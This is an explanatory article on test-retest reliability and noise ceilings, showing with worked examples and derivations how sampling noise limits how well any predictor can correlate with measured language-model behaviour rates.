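# Test-retest reliability as a ceiling on how well model behaviour can be predicted

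## Predicting a behaviour rate that is itself measured by sampling

Test-retest reliability is how closely two independent measurements of the same things agree. Psychologists developed the idea in the early twentieth century for mental tests, because a person who takes the same kind of test twice rarely gets the same score. It matters for research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. A model asked the same question twenty times may flatter the user in only three of its answers. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often it flatters by sampling, and twenty answers give only a rough estimate.

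Sampling also takes a lot of compute, so researchers build methods that need less of it to forecast how often a model will show some behaviour. They check the forecasts against sampled rates, usually with a correlation. A low correlation can mean that the forecasts are poor or that the sampled rates are too noisy for any forecast to match them closely.

### Units, contexts and seeds

A *unit* is one of the things a study ranks, such as a prompt, a scenario, a task, or a benchmark item. The *context* is the way a unit is presented to the model, including its exact wording, the earlier conversation, and the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). A study draws its contexts from a stated distribution. A *seed* is the randomness in one run. A sampling seed varies the response, while a training seed varies the trained model.

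The *behaviour rate* of a unit is the long-run frequency with which the model shows the behaviour on it, averaged over contexts and seeds. Nobody ever observes it exactly. What a study has instead is a *Monte Carlo estimate*, an average over a finite number of random draws. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sets one out in full. Its units are scenarios that offer a choice between two actions. Each scenario goes to the model in three question templates, each template comes in two versions with the actions in opposite order, and the model answers every version ten times, which makes sixty responses per scenario. For a single version the estimate is

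p̂ = (1/M) · Σ 1[response m chooses the action], with M = 10,

or in words, the share of the ten responses that choose the action. Averaging these shares with equal weight over the templates gives the scenario's measured rate.

A *predictor* is any method that gives each unit a score intended to track its behaviour rate, without using the measured responses. Some predictors ask the model how it is likely to behave, as in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). Others use the model's internals. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) that an answer will produce before the model has written any of it, then uses the forecast to predict behaviours such as deception. Its test data contain four answers per prompt, and it scores the forecast for each answer separately. If it had averaged the four into a rate, a prompt on which the model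 deceives a tenth of the time would have had a measured rate of zero about two times in three, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

### True rate plus noise

Classical test theory, the framework that grew up around mental testing, describes this situation with one equation. For unit i,

X_i = T_i + E_i,

where X is the measured rate, T the true rate and E the error. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, trace the definition of T to astronomy: the true value is the average that an observer would reach over endlessly many repetitions of the measurement. It follows at once that E averages to zero, because any lasting deviation would already belong to T. The equation therefore cannot be false, and it carries no information about the world until someone adds an assumption, namely that the errors in one measurement are independent of the errors in another.

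That assumption is hard to meet with people, who learn, tire, and remember their earlier answers. Borsboom and colleagues recount how the standard textbook of the theory, by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, avoided this problem with a thought experiment. An interviewer repeatedly asks an imaginary Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, and washes his brain after each reply so that he forgets it. His true score is the proportion of favourable replies. For retests of real people, Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* (1997), quotes a complaint from 1937 that giving the same test twice makes it look too reliable, because people remember material from one sitting to the next.

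A language model comes close to being Mr. Brown, whose memory is wiped between questions in the thought experiment. Each fresh call starts from the same network with no trace of the previous conversation, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, lists the ability to give independent repeat answers as one of the differences between these models and human subjects. This makes the thought experiment a routine procedure, but two measurements that use the same three wordings will still share any quirks of those wordings.

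In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a consequence of the equation. According to Traub, Spearman noticed that repeated measurements of a mental ability vary by chance from one trial to the next, and reasoned that this variation must weaken any correlation involving them. This weakening is called *attenuation*.

### The same six prompts, measured twice

The table below covers six prompts in which a user insists on a false claim, and the behaviour measured is the model giving in. The numbers are invented, so the table can include the true rates. Each measurement consists of 20 responses per prompt, each with a new context and a new seed.

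| Prompt | True rate | First measurement | Rank | Second measurement | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 3 of 20 (0.15) | 5 | 3 of 20 (0.15) | 5 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 6 | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 3 |
| C | 0.25 | 7 of 20 (0.35) | 3 | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 6 |
| D | 0.35 | 5 of 20 (0.25) | 4 | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 4 |
| E | 0.40 | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 1 | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 2 |
| F | 0.50 | 9 of 20 (0.45) | 2 | 11 of 20 (0.55) | 1 |

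The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. Its formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the column means. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it stays the same if someone rescales either column, so the sum is easiest in counts out of 20. The true rates correspond to 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 expected cases, and both that column and the first measurement have a mean of 6. The top of the fraction comes to 38 and the bottom to √(42 × 52), or 46.7, which gives a correlation of 0.81.

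The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When no two units tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

with d the difference between a unit's two ranks and n the number of units. The first measurement swaps each neighbouring pair in the true order (F with E, D with C, B with A), so every d is 1 and ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Because only the order counts, a predictor may give its scores on any scale at all and still earn a 1. Pearson correlation also demands that the distances come out in proportion.

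A predictor whose scores equal the true rates is the best possible, but its correlation with the first measurement is only 0.81 (Pearson) and 0.83 (Spearman), and with the second 0.77 and 0.71. Between the two measurements, prompt C drops from third place to last and prompt B rises from last to third, although neither the model nor the prompts have changed. The measurements correlate with each other at only 0.63 (Pearson) and 0.43 (Spearman). With six prompts, the exact values depend a lot on chance, but rankings also change between measurements in larger studies.

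Some of the variation between repeated measurements comes from the choice of contexts alone. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 instruction prompts by the accuracy that three small, older open-weight models reached with them on a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, then repeated the ranking on fresh random subsets of the questions. The models always took the most likely next token, so the variation came from the questions and not from sampling seeds. With 50 questions, the average Spearman correlation between two rankings ranged from 0.28 to 0.76, depending on the model and the benchmark. With 200 questions, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Highly correlated rankings could still disagree on the best prompt. In one setting with a correlation of 0.88, only two of ten pairs of rankings agreed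 on it.

Longer interactions add their own randomness. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. It runs 100 scenarios three times with each of three current models. A model's overall failure rate moved by only 3 to 5 percentage points between repeats, but 49 to 62% of the scenarios received the same pass-or-fail verdict all three times. Part of this variation comes from the simulated user, which steers the conversation differently on each run.

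Those two findings are consistent, since errors on single scenarios go in both directions and largely cancel in the average. This helps when comparing whole models, but not when predicting which scenarios bring out sycophancy, because each scenario carries its own error. The size of the error also depends on the behaviour. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes run-to-run noise as usually minimal for items with a plain right or wrong answer and more of a concern for essays, code and other open-ended output.

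### A forecaster that scores 0.57

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) built a forecaster for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published training data. The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. It reads one complete run (prompt, working and answer) and outputs a number between 0 and 1 in a single pass, whereas sampling would require many new runs of thousands of tokens each.

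Levy and colleagues trained the forecaster on two tasks. In *rerun consistency*, it forecasts how likely the model is to give the same answer if it is given the prompt again. To make the labels, they ran each prompt 10 times. If c of n valid runs share a given run's answer, that run's label is (c − 1)/(n − 1), the share of the other runs that agree with it. In *counterfactual sensitivity*, the forecaster estimates how much removing one segment of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence, would lower the chance of the same answer. These labels compare 10 runs of the original prompt with 10 runs of each shortened version, and they cover only prompts on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed.

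| Test correlation with the labels | Counterfactual sensitivity: Spearman | Pearson | Rerun consistency: Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.931 | 0.571 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same run | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.308 | 0.537 |
| GPT-5.4 reading the same run | 0.672 | 0.890 | 0.305 | 0.359 |

On rerun consistency, the trained forecaster clearly beats two much larger models that had no training on the task. The comparison is fair because all three are scored against the same labels. But the paper gives neither a noise ceiling nor a test-retest correlation from which to calculate one, so we cannot tell how far the forecaster's correlation of 0.571 is from the best possible score. Levy and colleagues calculated the 95% confidence interval, 0.476 to 0.657, by resampling the test prompts with their labels attached. The interval therefore reflects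 which prompts happened to be in the test set, but it does not correct for the way noise in the labels lowers the correlation.

A label built from nine other runs is coarse. Suppose the observed answer recurs with probability 0.6 on one prompt and 0.8 on another. If all ten runs are valid and independent, the labels will put the two prompts in the wrong order 11% of the time and tie them another 13%. Even a forecaster that knew both probabilities exactly would lose credit on about a quarter of such pairs. How many such pairs the test set contains depends on the spread of the true probabilities, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

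A score of 0.57 may come from a weak predictor or from noisy labels. The predictor has little room to improve if a perfect forecaster would have scored 0.60 on these labels, but a lot if it would have scored 0.95. The perfect forecaster's expected score can be estimated by measuring the behaviour rates twice, independently. For Pearson correlation, it is the square root of the correlation between the two sets of measurements.

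### A behaviour with a rate of one in ten

The following example puts figures on the limit by assuming that every source of variation is known. A model shows some behaviour in 10% of all responses across a large collection of prompts. Each response scores 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. A 0-or-1 score with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so a single response to a random prompt, in a random context and with a random seed, has variance 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, which comes from three sources.

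| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Between units | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Between contexts within a unit | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| Between samples within a context | 0.060 | 0.24 |

The split rests on the law of total variance, which says that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Wang applies the law once, to separate differences between questions from differences between repeated answers to one question. Applying it again within each unit separates differences between contexts from differences between samples. Wang wants to compare models' average scores, so differences between questions count as noise, because another draw of questions would shift the averages. A predictor that ranks questions, however, has to predict those differences.

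In the example, only the variance of 0.010 between prompts is signal. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.10 around a mean of 0.10, which is a wide spread in practice, since the model may almost never show the behaviour on one prompt and show it in three responses out of ten on another. A single response still does very little to distinguish the prompts, because eight ninths of its variance comes from the context and the sampling seed. Collecting ten responses per prompt, each in a new context, cuts those two parts to a tenth, (0.020 + 0.060)/10 = 0.008. The measured rates then have a total variance of 0.018, and slightly more than half of it comes from real differences between the prompts.

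## Why a perfect predictor can score at most the square root of the test-retest correlation

The *reliability* R of a measurement is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences between units. With ten responses per prompt, R in the example is 0.010/0.018, or 0.56. A second, independent set of ten responses per prompt should correlate with the first set at 0.56, while a perfect predictor should correlate with the first set at 0.75, the square root of 0.56. The predictor's correlation is higher because its predictions contain no noise, whereas the second set is as noisy as the first.

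### The correlation between two measurements

Let X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂ be two measurements of the same units, with T the true rate and E the error. The *covariance* of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation. Here the covariance splits into four parts:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E₂) + Cov(E₁, T) + Cov(E₁, E₂).

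The two middle parts are zero because the errors average to zero on every unit, whatever its true rate. The last part is zero if the two measurements are independent. That leaves only the variance of the true rates. Two measurements of the same size both have the variance Var(T) + Var(E), so their correlation is

Corr(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)] = R.

The formula uses only the average error variance, so the errors don't have to be equally large on every unit. For example, twenty responses estimate a rate of 0.02 with much less error than a rate of 0.5. Errors in human ratings also vary, because raters agree more about some items than about others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling for that case.

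### The best score any predictor can get

Now replace the second measurement with a predictor f, which gives each unit a fixed score. Its covariance with the measured rates is

Cov(f, X) = Cov(f, T) + Cov(f, E) = Cov(f, T).

The error term drops out because f gives a unit the same score however its sampled responses turn out, and the errors on that unit average to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits what is left. It says that the covariance of two quantities can never be larger than the product of their standard deviations, which is the same as saying that no correlation exceeds 1. So Cov(f, T) is at most SD(f) · SD(T), and dividing by SD(f) · SD(X) gives

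Corr(f, X) ≤ SD(T) / SD(X) = √R.

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a blog post about recordings from neurons, gives the full derivation. It defines the ceiling as the highest correlation that any function of the unit could achieve, so the limit applies to every prediction method. Even a predictor with complete knowledge of the model and the prompt could not exceed it, because the remaining variation comes from random draws that have not happened yet.

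A predictor reaches the limit of √R only if its scores are an increasing linear function of the true rates. The units don't matter, so a predictor that doubles every rate still reaches the limit. A predictor that ranks every prompt correctly but on a curved scale, such as the logarithm of the rate, scores below √R. Many studies therefore use rank correlations, which need a separate analysis.

The same steps also give an exact formula for any noiseless predictor:

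Corr(f, X) = Corr(f, T) · √R.

Noise in the measured rates multiplies the predictor's correlation with the true rates by √R. With only one response per prompt, R in the running example is 0.010/0.09, or 0.11, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of 0.33 with the single responses.

Cumlin tested the square-root relation on four collections of human ratings. Since no public dataset had been rated twice, Cumlin split each item's ratings into two halves, estimated the ceiling from one half, and compared its square with the correlation between the halves. Both numbers were 0.800 for a set of speech clips, and they were 0.710 and 0.701 for a set of films. In a second speech dataset both were 0.281, so a perfect predictor of the averages over half the ratings would score 0.53. The largest gap was in a set of 60 songs, at 0.478 against 0.502. The agreement supports the algebra, although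 splitting one dataset cannot reveal errors that both halves share.

### Reruns, noiseless predictors and noisy predictors

Many predictors are noisy too. If a researcher asks a model to forecast its own behaviour, the forecast may change from one call to the next. A trained predictor may give different scores after training with another seed. Such a predictor has a reliability of its own, R_p, which is the expected correlation between two independent sets of its scores. If its noise is independent of the noise in the measured rates, the expected correlation is

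Corr(P, X) = ρ · √(R_p · R),

where P is the noisy prediction and ρ is the *true correlation*, the one that would remain if someone averaged all the noise out of both sides. This is the *attenuation formula*. A noiseless predictor has R_p = 1, which leaves ρ · √R. A rerun has ρ = 1 and R_p = R, which gives √(R · R), or simply R.

| Reliability of the measured rates (R) | Expected score of a rerun of the same size | Expected score of a perfect, noiseless predictor | Expected score of a predictor with true correlation 1 and reliability 0.81 |
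|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The same formula applies to comparing two sets of measurements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares the internal representations of truth in different language models, and measures how well each model's result repeats when only the sampling seed changes. If one measure has a test-retest correlation of 0.80 and the other 0.90, the expected correlation between them is at most √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85, even when the underlying structure is identical.

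The same reasoning can also show that a low correlation is not just the result of noise. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions and recorded how each model's accuracy changed on each question. They estimated each change from 20 responses with the added text and 20 without it. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Even if the measured changes had a reliability of only 0.50 in every model, a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as 0.15, far outside the 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.02 around the measured average. The changes were also larger than sampling noise alone would produce, so the added text seems to affect accuracy on different questions in different models.

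*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides a direct check of the formula, using scores of spoken English. Its target is the average judgement of 80 trained raters. For fluency, that average has a reliability of 0.979, while a single rater has a reliability of only 0.371. The formula predicts that a single rater's correlation with the average will be √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, and the measured value was 0.62. A perfect scorer could reach √0.979, or 0.99. The automated scorer's correlation, corrected for noise in the target, is 0.83. The ceiling in the title is a single rater's correlation with the average, so a less noisy method can beat it and still fall well short of the mathematical limit.

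### Scoring higher than a rerun

The gap between R and √R is widest when R is 0.25, but it is still large at the reliabilities in the table. In the running example, R is 0.56 and √R is 0.75. A noiseless predictor that scores 0.65 there correlates with the measured rates more strongly than a second set of ten responses would, which can look like an error or a sign that the predictor had access to the answers.

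Dividing the predictor's score of 0.65 by √R gives its correlation with the true rates, about 0.87. The measured rates correlate with the true rates at only 0.75, because they are the true rates plus noise. The predictor therefore tracks the true rates more closely than rates measured from ten responses per prompt do. To track them equally well by sampling, a researcher would need about 25 responses per prompt, each in a new context. This is plausible because a predictor trained on thousands of prompts can learn which features of a prompt raise the rate, and the errors in its training data largely cancel out.

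A predictor's score also sets a lower bound on the reliability of the measured rates. If a noiseless predictor scores r, then R must be at least r², apart from chance variation in the sample. The forecaster that Levy and colleagues trained had a Pearson correlation of 0.931 with its labels for counterfactual sensitivity, so the reliability of those labels is at least about 0.87. For rerun consistency the correlation was 0.667, so the reliability is at least 0.44. The ceiling for rerun consistency could therefore be anywhere between 0.67 and 1, and only a second measurement could narrow that range.

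### From mental tests to brain recordings

The attenuation formula goes back to Spearman's 1904 paper *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*, which introduced the idea of reliability, according to a biographical article from the Personality Project. Spearman used the formula in the other direction, to recover the true correlation between two abilities from two imperfect tests. He divided the observed correlation by √(R_x · R_y), where R_x and R_y are the reliabilities of the tests.

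Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* soon included a short proof that the observed correlation must be smaller than the true one if errors of observation are unrelated to the true values and to each other. Yule also pointed out that merely collecting more observations does not remove the difference. For behaviour rates, this means that the ceiling rises with more responses per prompt but not with more prompts in the test set.

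Neuroscientists later needed the same limit for predictors, and they call it the *noise ceiling*. A neuron fires at a slightly different rate each time an animal sees the same picture, so no model that uses only the picture can predict every recording. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the noise ceiling as the expected correlation that the unknown true model would achieve, given the noise in the data. The method makes a table for each person of how differently a brain region responds to each pair of stimuli. It then correlates a model's table with each person's table and averages the correlations.

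Since nobody has the true model, Nili and colleagues bracket its score with two estimates. They get the upper one by correlating each person's table with the average over everybody, which is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. They get the lower one by leaving the person out of the average, which is too low because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy. In the attenuation formula, the average over the other people is a noisy predictor. With only two people, it would be a single rerun, and the lower estimate would equal R.

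This advice also applies directly to behaviour rates. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they should improve the measurement, because they cannot detect any remaining faults in the model with the present data.

### When the rerun's score becomes the limit

Chen and Bonner (2024) observe in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling* that neuroscientists often define the noise ceiling as the reliability of the brain data, without taking the square root, and regard it as the highest similarity any model can reach. Chen and Bonner instead use √(R_x · R_y), where R_x is the reliability of the model and R_y is the reliability of the brain data. For a noiseless model, R_x is 1, so the ceiling is √R_y.

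*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) contains the same mix-up. The study asked 21 language models to list what comes to mind for abstract words such as "justice", sorted the answers into categories such as emotions or social situations, and correlated the category frequencies for each word with those from human participants. Its human ceiling is the correlation between two independent panels of people, which the paper describes as "the largest r a noiseless model could expect to reach".

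In their second experiment, they obtained this ceiling by splitting the participants at random 1,000 times and projecting the result to the full panel, which gave 0.924. Another human panel would be expected to score 0.924, but a noiseless model could reach about 0.96. The best model scored 0.37, so the paper's main finding of a large gap between models and people holds whichever ceiling is used.

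The choice matters more where reliability is low. Chlapanis and colleagues also had the models rate words on fixed scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion, and compared this task with free generation. They report the average score of the 21 models as a percentage of the panel-to-panel correlation. The last column below instead divides the average score by the square root of that correlation. This column is approximate because the published values are averages over several scales or categories.

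| Task and words | Average model score | Panel-to-panel correlation (R) | Score as a share of R | Score as a share of √R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, all 751 words | 0.631 | 0.871 | 72.5% | 68% |
| Rating, the 378 most abstract words | 0.543 | 0.751 | 72.4% | 63% |
| Rating, 93 words used in both tasks | 0.578 | 0.738 | 78.4% | 67% |
| Generation, the same 93 words | 0.308 | 0.966 | 31.8% | 31% |

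Models still do far better at rating than at generation, although the difference on the shared words shrinks from 47 percentage points to 36. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' lower scores on abstract words to the narrower range of those words' ratings, because the models reach the same share of R on abstract words as on all words. Against √R, the share falls from 68% to 63%, so the matching shares of R are no longer evidence for that explanation. A narrower range may still be the cause, since it also lowers a predictor's correlation with the true values.

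*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the emotions that pictures evoke, also treats the correlation between two halves of the raters as a bound on every model. For arousal, meaning how stirring a picture is, the halves correlated at 0.69 in one dataset. A noiseless predictor could reach 0.83 against the average of one half, and more against the average of all the raters. On sadness and joy, the best model reached at least 98% of the paper's bound, but the real limit is higher, so there is more room for improvement than that figure suggests. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meanings, instead gives the reliability as the expected correlation between two groups of raters and takes its square root as the ceiling for a model.

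R is still worth reporting if it is labelled correctly. It can be used to check whether a predictor agrees with the measurement as well as a repeat of the measurement would. A lab that wants to replace a second round of sampling with a predictor needs this comparison, and so does anyone asking whether a model matches a human panel. R is also the ceiling on the *squared* correlation, r², which is the share of variance that a predictor explains. This may be one reason R is mistaken for the ceiling on r, for which it is too low.

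### A ceiling with noise on both sides

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained image-recognition networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures, using the average rating from 25 participants. The average ratings from two random groups of 12 and 13 participants correlated at 0.50, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.67 for the average of all 25. The square root of that reliability gives a ceiling of 0.82.

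The networks' predictions also varied between training runs. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each network type with different random seeds and different divisions of the pictures, then correlated the copies' predictions. The average correlations, which serve as R_p, ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. With these values, √(R_p · R) lowers the ceiling for a single trained copy to between 0.74 and 0.78.

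| Network | Reliability of its predictions | Ceiling for one copy | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| VGG19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ResNet152 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The best networks reached about 80% of the lower ceiling, and none scored above 0.67, the expected score of another 25 participants. Copies of ResNet152 agreed closely with each other but much less with people, so a reliable predictor can still be a poor one.

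The lower ceiling, 0.78, is what one copy of the network should score if all copies share a perfect underlying prediction and differ from it only by noise. A lucky copy could do better, but its limit is 0.82, because a trained network gives a picture the same score every time and is therefore a fixed function of the picture. Averaging many copies removes most of the noise between them and moves the expected ceiling back towards 0.82. Re Depaolini and Hasson did find that combining networks improved the predictions.

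### When a score can exceed the limit

The derivation assumes that the predictor's errors are independent of the noise in the measured rates. A predictor that has access to the measured responses, or that shares some of their randomness, can match part of the noise and score above √R.

A score can also exceed the ceiling by luck, because √R limits the correlation over the whole population of units and random draws, not necessarily in a small sample. For the six prompts measured twice in the previous section, the true rates have a variance of 0.0175 and the average error variance with 20 responses is 0.0096, so R is 0.65 and the ceiling is 0.80. The true rates correlated with the first measurement at 0.81, slightly above the ceiling, and with the second at 0.77.

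Chance affects the score less on larger test sets. If the true rates and errors in the running example were roughly normally distributed, a perfect predictor tested on 100 prompts would score between 0.64 and 0.82 in 95% of studies, around an expected value of 0.75. With 1,000 prompts, the range would be 0.72 to 0.77. A score of 0.80 on 100 prompts could therefore occur by chance without shared noise, but on 1,000 prompts it would be a good reason to look for shared noise.

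## Whether the limit holds for rank correlation

Levy and colleagues evaluate their forecaster mainly by Spearman correlation, as do many other studies of predictors. The proof for Pearson correlation does not cover Spearman correlation, because ranking changes the noise. The prompt with the highest true rate can drop in rank when measured again but can't rise, so its errors in rank do not average to zero. A square-root limit still holds, as long as the correlation between the two measurements is also a Spearman correlation.

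### The proof on ranks

The *population rank* of a measured rate is the share of all measured rates that lie below it, plus half the share that equal it:

G = P(X′ < X) + ½ · P(X′ = X),

where X′ is the measured rate of another unit drawn at random. In a large test set, the Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of these ranks.

Two measurements of one unit give two ranks, G₁ and G₂, which vary independently around a common average m. That average differs from unit to unit. The covariance of G₁ and G₂ across units is therefore the variance of m, and the rank test-retest correlation is

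R_S = Var(m) / Var(G).

*Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the same quantity for any clustered data, as the rank correlation between two random observations from the same cluster. Here each cluster is a unit, and each observation is a complete measurement of that unit.

Now let H be the population rank of a predictor's score. H is fixed for each unit, so its covariance with G comes entirely from m, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

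Corr(H, G) = Corr(H, m) · √R_S ≤ √R_S.

This argument does not require the measured rate to be a true rate plus noise. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (Tu, Li and Shepherd, 2024) arrives at the same product from a more general formula, which splits a Spearman correlation into one term for differences between clusters and another for how the two variables vary together within a cluster. Here each unit is a cluster, and a noiseless predictor does not vary within a unit, so the second term is zero.

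As before, a predictor's score sets a lower bound on reliability. For the rerun-consistency labels from Levy and colleagues, the forecaster's Spearman correlation of 0.571 means R_S is at least about 0.33.

Even a perfect predictor usually falls a little short of √R_S. It would reach that limit only if H were a straight-line function of m. If no two units share a score, H is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but m is concentrated towards the middle because the best unit sometimes measures below its true place and the worst sometimes measures above.

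Ranking prompts by their true rates is not always the best prediction either. Suppose each measurement takes ten responses in a single context. Prompt A always produces the behaviour in one context out of ten and never in the others, so its true rate is 10%. Prompt B produces it in 8% of responses in every context. B will measure higher than A 51% of the time and lower only 10% of the time, so a predictor would usually score better by ranking B first.

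### When rates are normally distributed

If the true rates and the errors both follow normal distributions, a Pearson correlation r corresponds to a Spearman correlation of

ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2).

This formula gives both the rank test-retest correlation (with r = R) and the score of a perfect predictor (with r = √R).

| Reliability R | Pearson ceiling √R | Rank test-retest R_S | Rank limit √R_S | Spearman score of a perfect predictor |
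|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.239 | 0.489 | 0.483 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.695 | 0.690 |
| 0.64 | 0.800 | 0.622 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| 0.81 | 0.900 | 0.796 | 0.892 | 0.891 |

The rank limit is too high by less than 0.01 in every row of the table, which hardly matters in practice. Using the Pearson ceiling for a Spearman score gives a slightly larger error, up to 0.017. The choice of coefficient often makes only a modest difference to scores in real data too. *Strangers to Themselves* scores its predictors of model behaviour by Pearson correlation and then repeats the comparison with Spearman. No method's average changed by more than 0.05, and the methods stayed in the same order.

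### Prompts that measure at exactly zero

Rates of rare behaviours are not normally distributed. In the running example, the average rate is 0.10 and each prompt gets ten responses, so many prompts will show no cases of the behaviour. If the true rates follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1) with the example's mean and variance, half of all prompts will have a measured rate of zero.

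Tied units each get the average of the ranks they occupy, called the *midrank*. The invented example below has eight prompts, numbered from the lowest true rate to the highest, with ten responses each. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Prompt | True rate | First measurement | Midrank | Second measurement | Midrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
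| 3 | 0.03 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 1 of 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0 of 10 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 6 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 3 of 10 | 7 | 2 of 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 4 of 10 | 8 | 5 of 10 | 8 |

The first measurement never ranks a prompt above one with a higher true rate. But a predictor whose scores equal the true rates has a Spearman correlation of only 0.87 with it, because the measurement ties five prompts that the predictor ranks separately. The predictor's correlation with the second measurement is 0.71. The correlation between the two measurements is 0.72, though the shortcut formula for data without ties would wrongly give 0.79.

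In a large test set where a share p of the units measure at zero and no others tie, a predictor that gives every unit a different score can reach a rank correlation of at most √(1 − p³). This limit is 0.94 when half the units are at zero, 0.70 when 80% are, and 0.52 when 90% are. It can apply even when the test-retest correlation R_S is 1, as it would be if the same half of the prompts measured at zero every time and the rest always kept their order. A predictor that gave those zero prompts different scores still could not exceed 0.94, while one that gave them all the same score could reach 1.

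Ties can also collect at the top of the scale, because Levy and colleagues give every run of a prompt a rerun-consistency label of 1 when all ten runs agree.

Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, prove a different maximum, 1 − max(p₁³, p₂³), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of zeros in the two variables. This corrects an earlier published formula. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to counts. In one set of its simulations, the average coefficient is low, at 0.35, but close to the maximum of 0.40 for those simulations.

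Their maximum applies to a version of Spearman's coefficient that doesn't divide by the standard deviations of the midranks. In a large sample, this version equals the average coefficient from breaking ties at random. Standard software computes the Pearson correlation of midranks, which can still reach 1 for two variables with the same zeros. Either version gives a valid limit if the researcher uses it for both the predictor's score and the test-retest correlation, as the running example shows under the beta distribution.

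| Treatment of ties | Rank test-retest R_S | Rank limit √R_S | Score of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midranks | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Ties broken at random | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The normal formula would put the perfect predictor at 0.73, which is too high for either version. The correlation is undefined for a predictor that gives every unit the same score, and *Strangers to Themselves* counts such cases as zero.

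### Averaging before ranking

Researchers often use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a measurement with the full number of samples from the correlation between smaller measurements. The formula is exact for averages of equally reliable measurements with independent errors. Applied to rank correlations, it gives the reliability of an *average of ranks*, but a study normally averages the responses first and then ranks the averages.

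The table shows this difference in the running example, again with beta-distributed true rates and midranks for ties. It compares the projected values with the actual rank test-retest correlation for ten responses.

| Starting point | Rank correlation between two such measurements | Projected to ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Five responses per prompt | 0.35 | 0.52 |
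| Ten responses per prompt | 0.50 | no projection needed |

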